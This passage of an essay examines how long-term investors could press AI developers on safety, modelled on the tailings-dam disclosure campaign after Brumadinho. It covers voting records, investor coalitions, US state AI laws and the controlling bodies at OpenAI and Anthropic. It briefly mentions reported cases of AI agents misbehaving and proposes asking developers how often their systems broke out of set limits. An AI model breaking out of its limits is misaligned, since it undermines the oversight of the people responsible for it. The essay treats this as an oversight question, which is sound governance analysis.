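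If the fund enforced these expectations, they would cover much of what a cautious owner might want from a developer. But its stated starting point is to support boards, and in 2025 it voted with them on 94% of all resolutions, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Long-term value*. That figure covers routine business at thousands of companies, so it doesn't show how the fund treats AI. Still, unless the fund treats AI differently, a board that ignores its expectations has little reason to fear its vote.

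American investors have written less about AI into their policies. In February 2026, Majority Action found no explicit mention of AI in the voting policies of the 25 largest US asset managers or the 25 largest public pension funds. Two smaller funds, in San Francisco and Vermont, had policies under which they might vote against directors, but only after poor oversight of AI had harmed shareholders. Such a policy may help with ordinary failures, but it would take effect too late to prevent a disaster, and it doesn't cover harm to people other than shareholders.

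The British pension fund Railpen goes further and may vote against the responsible director where it finds inadequate governance and "egregious social impact". Yet in its AI framework, Railpen describes the long-term risks as "virtually unknown" and concentrates on short- and medium-term ones. That is understandable, because a fund can more easily ask about discrimination or privacy than about a hazard nobody has seen. But an investor with obligations decades ahead has therefore set aside the risks for which its long horizon should matter most.

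Investors have also worked together through the Collective Impact Coalition for Ethical AI, which has 64 investor members with $11.3 trillion in assets. Since 2022, it has asked technology companies to publish AI principles and explain how they apply them. According to the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025), 52 of the 76 companies the coalition approached responded in some way, and 19 of the first 44 published AI principles for the first time while investors were pressing them. Some companies acknowledged that the coalition had led them to publish sooner.

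The largest American cloud companies mostly avoided talks with the coalition, whereas in the tailings campaign the largest mining companies were the most likely to answer, because their trade body was helping to write the standard. The AI coalition has had more success with hardware makers, telephone companies and software firms, whose products carry less of the risk that the most advanced models pose. Publishing AI principles also takes little effort, yet only nine companies published their first set in 2025, down from 19 in 2024, the World Benchmarking Alliance reports.

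Some investors deliberately avoid the leading developers. Federated Hermes, another manager active on AI, concentrates on smaller companies that build applications, partly because their executives are easier to reach. In 2025, CalSTRS spoke to 18 companies about AI's effects on jobs. Both choices make sense for a small team with limited time, but they leave other investors to engage with the developers of the riskiest models.

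Six days after the Brumadinho dam collapse, investors called for a global standard. In 2026, OpenAI disclosed a series of cases in which its AI agents had misbehaved, and safety staff resigned from OpenAI and Anthropic. No large shareholder appears to have responded with a comparable public demand. The closest was a joint statement in October, in which investors with more than $11 trillion asked companies for AI principles, board oversight, evidence of implementation and assessments of impact. Caldecott calls the statement important but notes that it takes no position on the questions that divide investors. At a large investor conference that month, he heard many calls for AI policies but very little about what they should contain.

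Investors may still be working out what to ask of AI developers. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Role of Investors in AI Governance* (2026) describes six meetings at which 62 institutional investors from 12 countries, most of whom worked in stewardship teams, discussed what they could aim for and what help they would need. The Church of England had started working out what to ask of mining companies before Brumadinho, which is one reason it could act so quickly.

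### What a tailings-style campaign would ask

The mining investors wrote to 727 companies. A campaign on advanced AI could begin with about a dozen, including the private ones. Investors would send all of them the same questions on the same day, set a deadline, and ask the chief executive or the chair of the board to approve the published answers. They might ask each developer:

- which advanced models it uses internally, as well as those it sells
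- which dangerous abilities it tests for, and what result would stop a release
- who outside the company tested each model, for how long and with what access
- who can block a release, and whether anyone has done so
- how often its systems have broken out of the limits set for them, including cases that did no harm.

Harmless cases matter because disasters are too rare to be used to judge a developer's safety. They would serve the same purpose as the warning levels at a tailings dam. The most careful developer may report the most cases, just as the most careful mining company may report the most unstable dams, so investors shouldn't punish a high count. They would learn more from checking whether the same fault keeps returning after the company says it has fixed it.

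The next step is a common standard. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* reported on 4 December 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the signatories of ten principles for responsible development. These broad principles are much less specific than the tailings standard's 77 auditable requirements. An auditor needs specifics, such as how many days of access to a model are enough.

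Outside experts are already working on standards for testing AI systems. In September 2026, more than 200 people signed a letter on the minimum conditions for credible testing from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of organisations that test AI systems. A month later, researchers at two American think tanks published principles for independent evaluation with 141 signatories. Pielemeier found that both groups wanted shared standards, but that the organisers of the year's letters had worked separately and attracted few of the same signatories. Large investors could help by choosing one standard and asking every developer to adopt it. They should also keep the AI industry from writing the rules for its own audits, as the mining industry's trade body did for mining.

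Independent audits could take too long to set up. Nearly eight years after Brumadinho, the tailings institute had still not certified a dam. Dams change slowly, but AI developers release new models every few months, so a similar delay would leave many generations of models unaudited. Investors would do better to start with the organisations that already test models and tighten the rules later.

Finally, investors would vote against directors at companies that refused. At Meta, the director John Elkann won an estimated 44.6% of the votes not controlled by Zuckerberg in 2026 but kept his seat. At Alphabet, John Hennessy, who chairs the governance committee, won an estimated 53.8% of the votes outside the founder class. Opposition at that level embarrasses these boards but cannot remove their directors. It could remove directors at Amazon and Microsoft, so a campaign would have more force if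 investors also judged those directors on the safety of the models their companies finance and sell. OpenAI has no public shareholder vote.

### What state law already requires

No government could have made mining companies around the world disclose their dams, but American states have already passed laws requiring several of the things that long-horizon owners would probably ask of AI developers.

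| Request | What state law requires | What investors could add |
|---|---|---|
| A published safety framework | California since January 2026, New York from January 2027 | The same questions to every developer, wherever it is |
| Reports of serious incidents | To the state within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York | Publication, and reports of near misses |
| An independent audit | Illinois, every year from 2028 | An earlier start and a common standard |
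| Protection for whistleblowers | California | Questions about how the company treats staff who raise concerns |
| Consequences for directors | No shareholder vote on safety | Votes against directors where outside investors can win |

A disclosure campaign would therefore achieve less for AI than it did for tailings dams. Investors could still make the answers easier to compare and ask developers outside these states for the same answers. They could also check whether a company follows its own framework. New York's law leaves that check to officials who may have few staff for it.

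Investors could also make a violation more expensive. New York's RAISE Act sets a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation, about a millionth of what Anthropic was worth when it listed. If news of a violation made Anthropic's shares fall by 0.1%, shareholders would lose about $1.1 billion, more than 1,000 times the fine. This works only if investors care about the violation. If they think it helped the company move faster, the shares could rise.

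State AI laws make it easier for American asset managers to raise AI governance with developers. Majority Action argues that these laws give investors stronger grounds to treat it as a priority, because a company that breaks them faces legal risk. Even under its settlement, Vanguard could probably ask a developer whether it complies with the RAISE Act, since that question doesn't rely on any theory about the wider market.

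### What a mission-bound controller can do

The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can replace a majority of the directors. No long-horizon investor has either power. An investor would have to notice the danger and then persuade other shareholders and the founders, and the model would probably be on sale by then.

These bodies can also consider harm that a pension fund would leave out of its calculation. A pension fund that accepts a loss has to show that its members benefit, for example because their other shares are safer. The Trust and the Foundation can act because people might die, even if share prices would hardly change. The Trust has no financial stake to protect, although the Foundation has a very large one.

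But each body controls only one company. If the Foundation stopped a release and a rival released a similar model, the world might not be much safer. A diversified investor can ask both companies to stop. The two bodies also don't face the pressure that owners put on each other. Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors, so outside shareholders can't replace a trustee who fails to act.

A board's legal power may not be enough in a crisis either. A board that halts a profitable model could face a revolt by staff and investors like the one that brought Sam Altman back to OpenAI in 2023, and staff and investors now have far more money at stake. Patient owners could make a halt easier to sustain by promising beforehand to keep their shares through a delay and to buy new ones if other investors withdrew. A mining investor that keeps its shares after a company reports an unstable dam does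 something similar, because the company then loses less by reporting the problem.

Such a promise would be risky for a fund unless it knew how the controller made decisions. The fund could ask the Trust and the Foundation whether they have safety experts who don't work for the company, how early they see test results, and how many releases they have delayed. A controller that has never delayed a release may have had no reason to, or may not have been looking closely. The fund can't tell which from the outside, so it should ask before a crisis.
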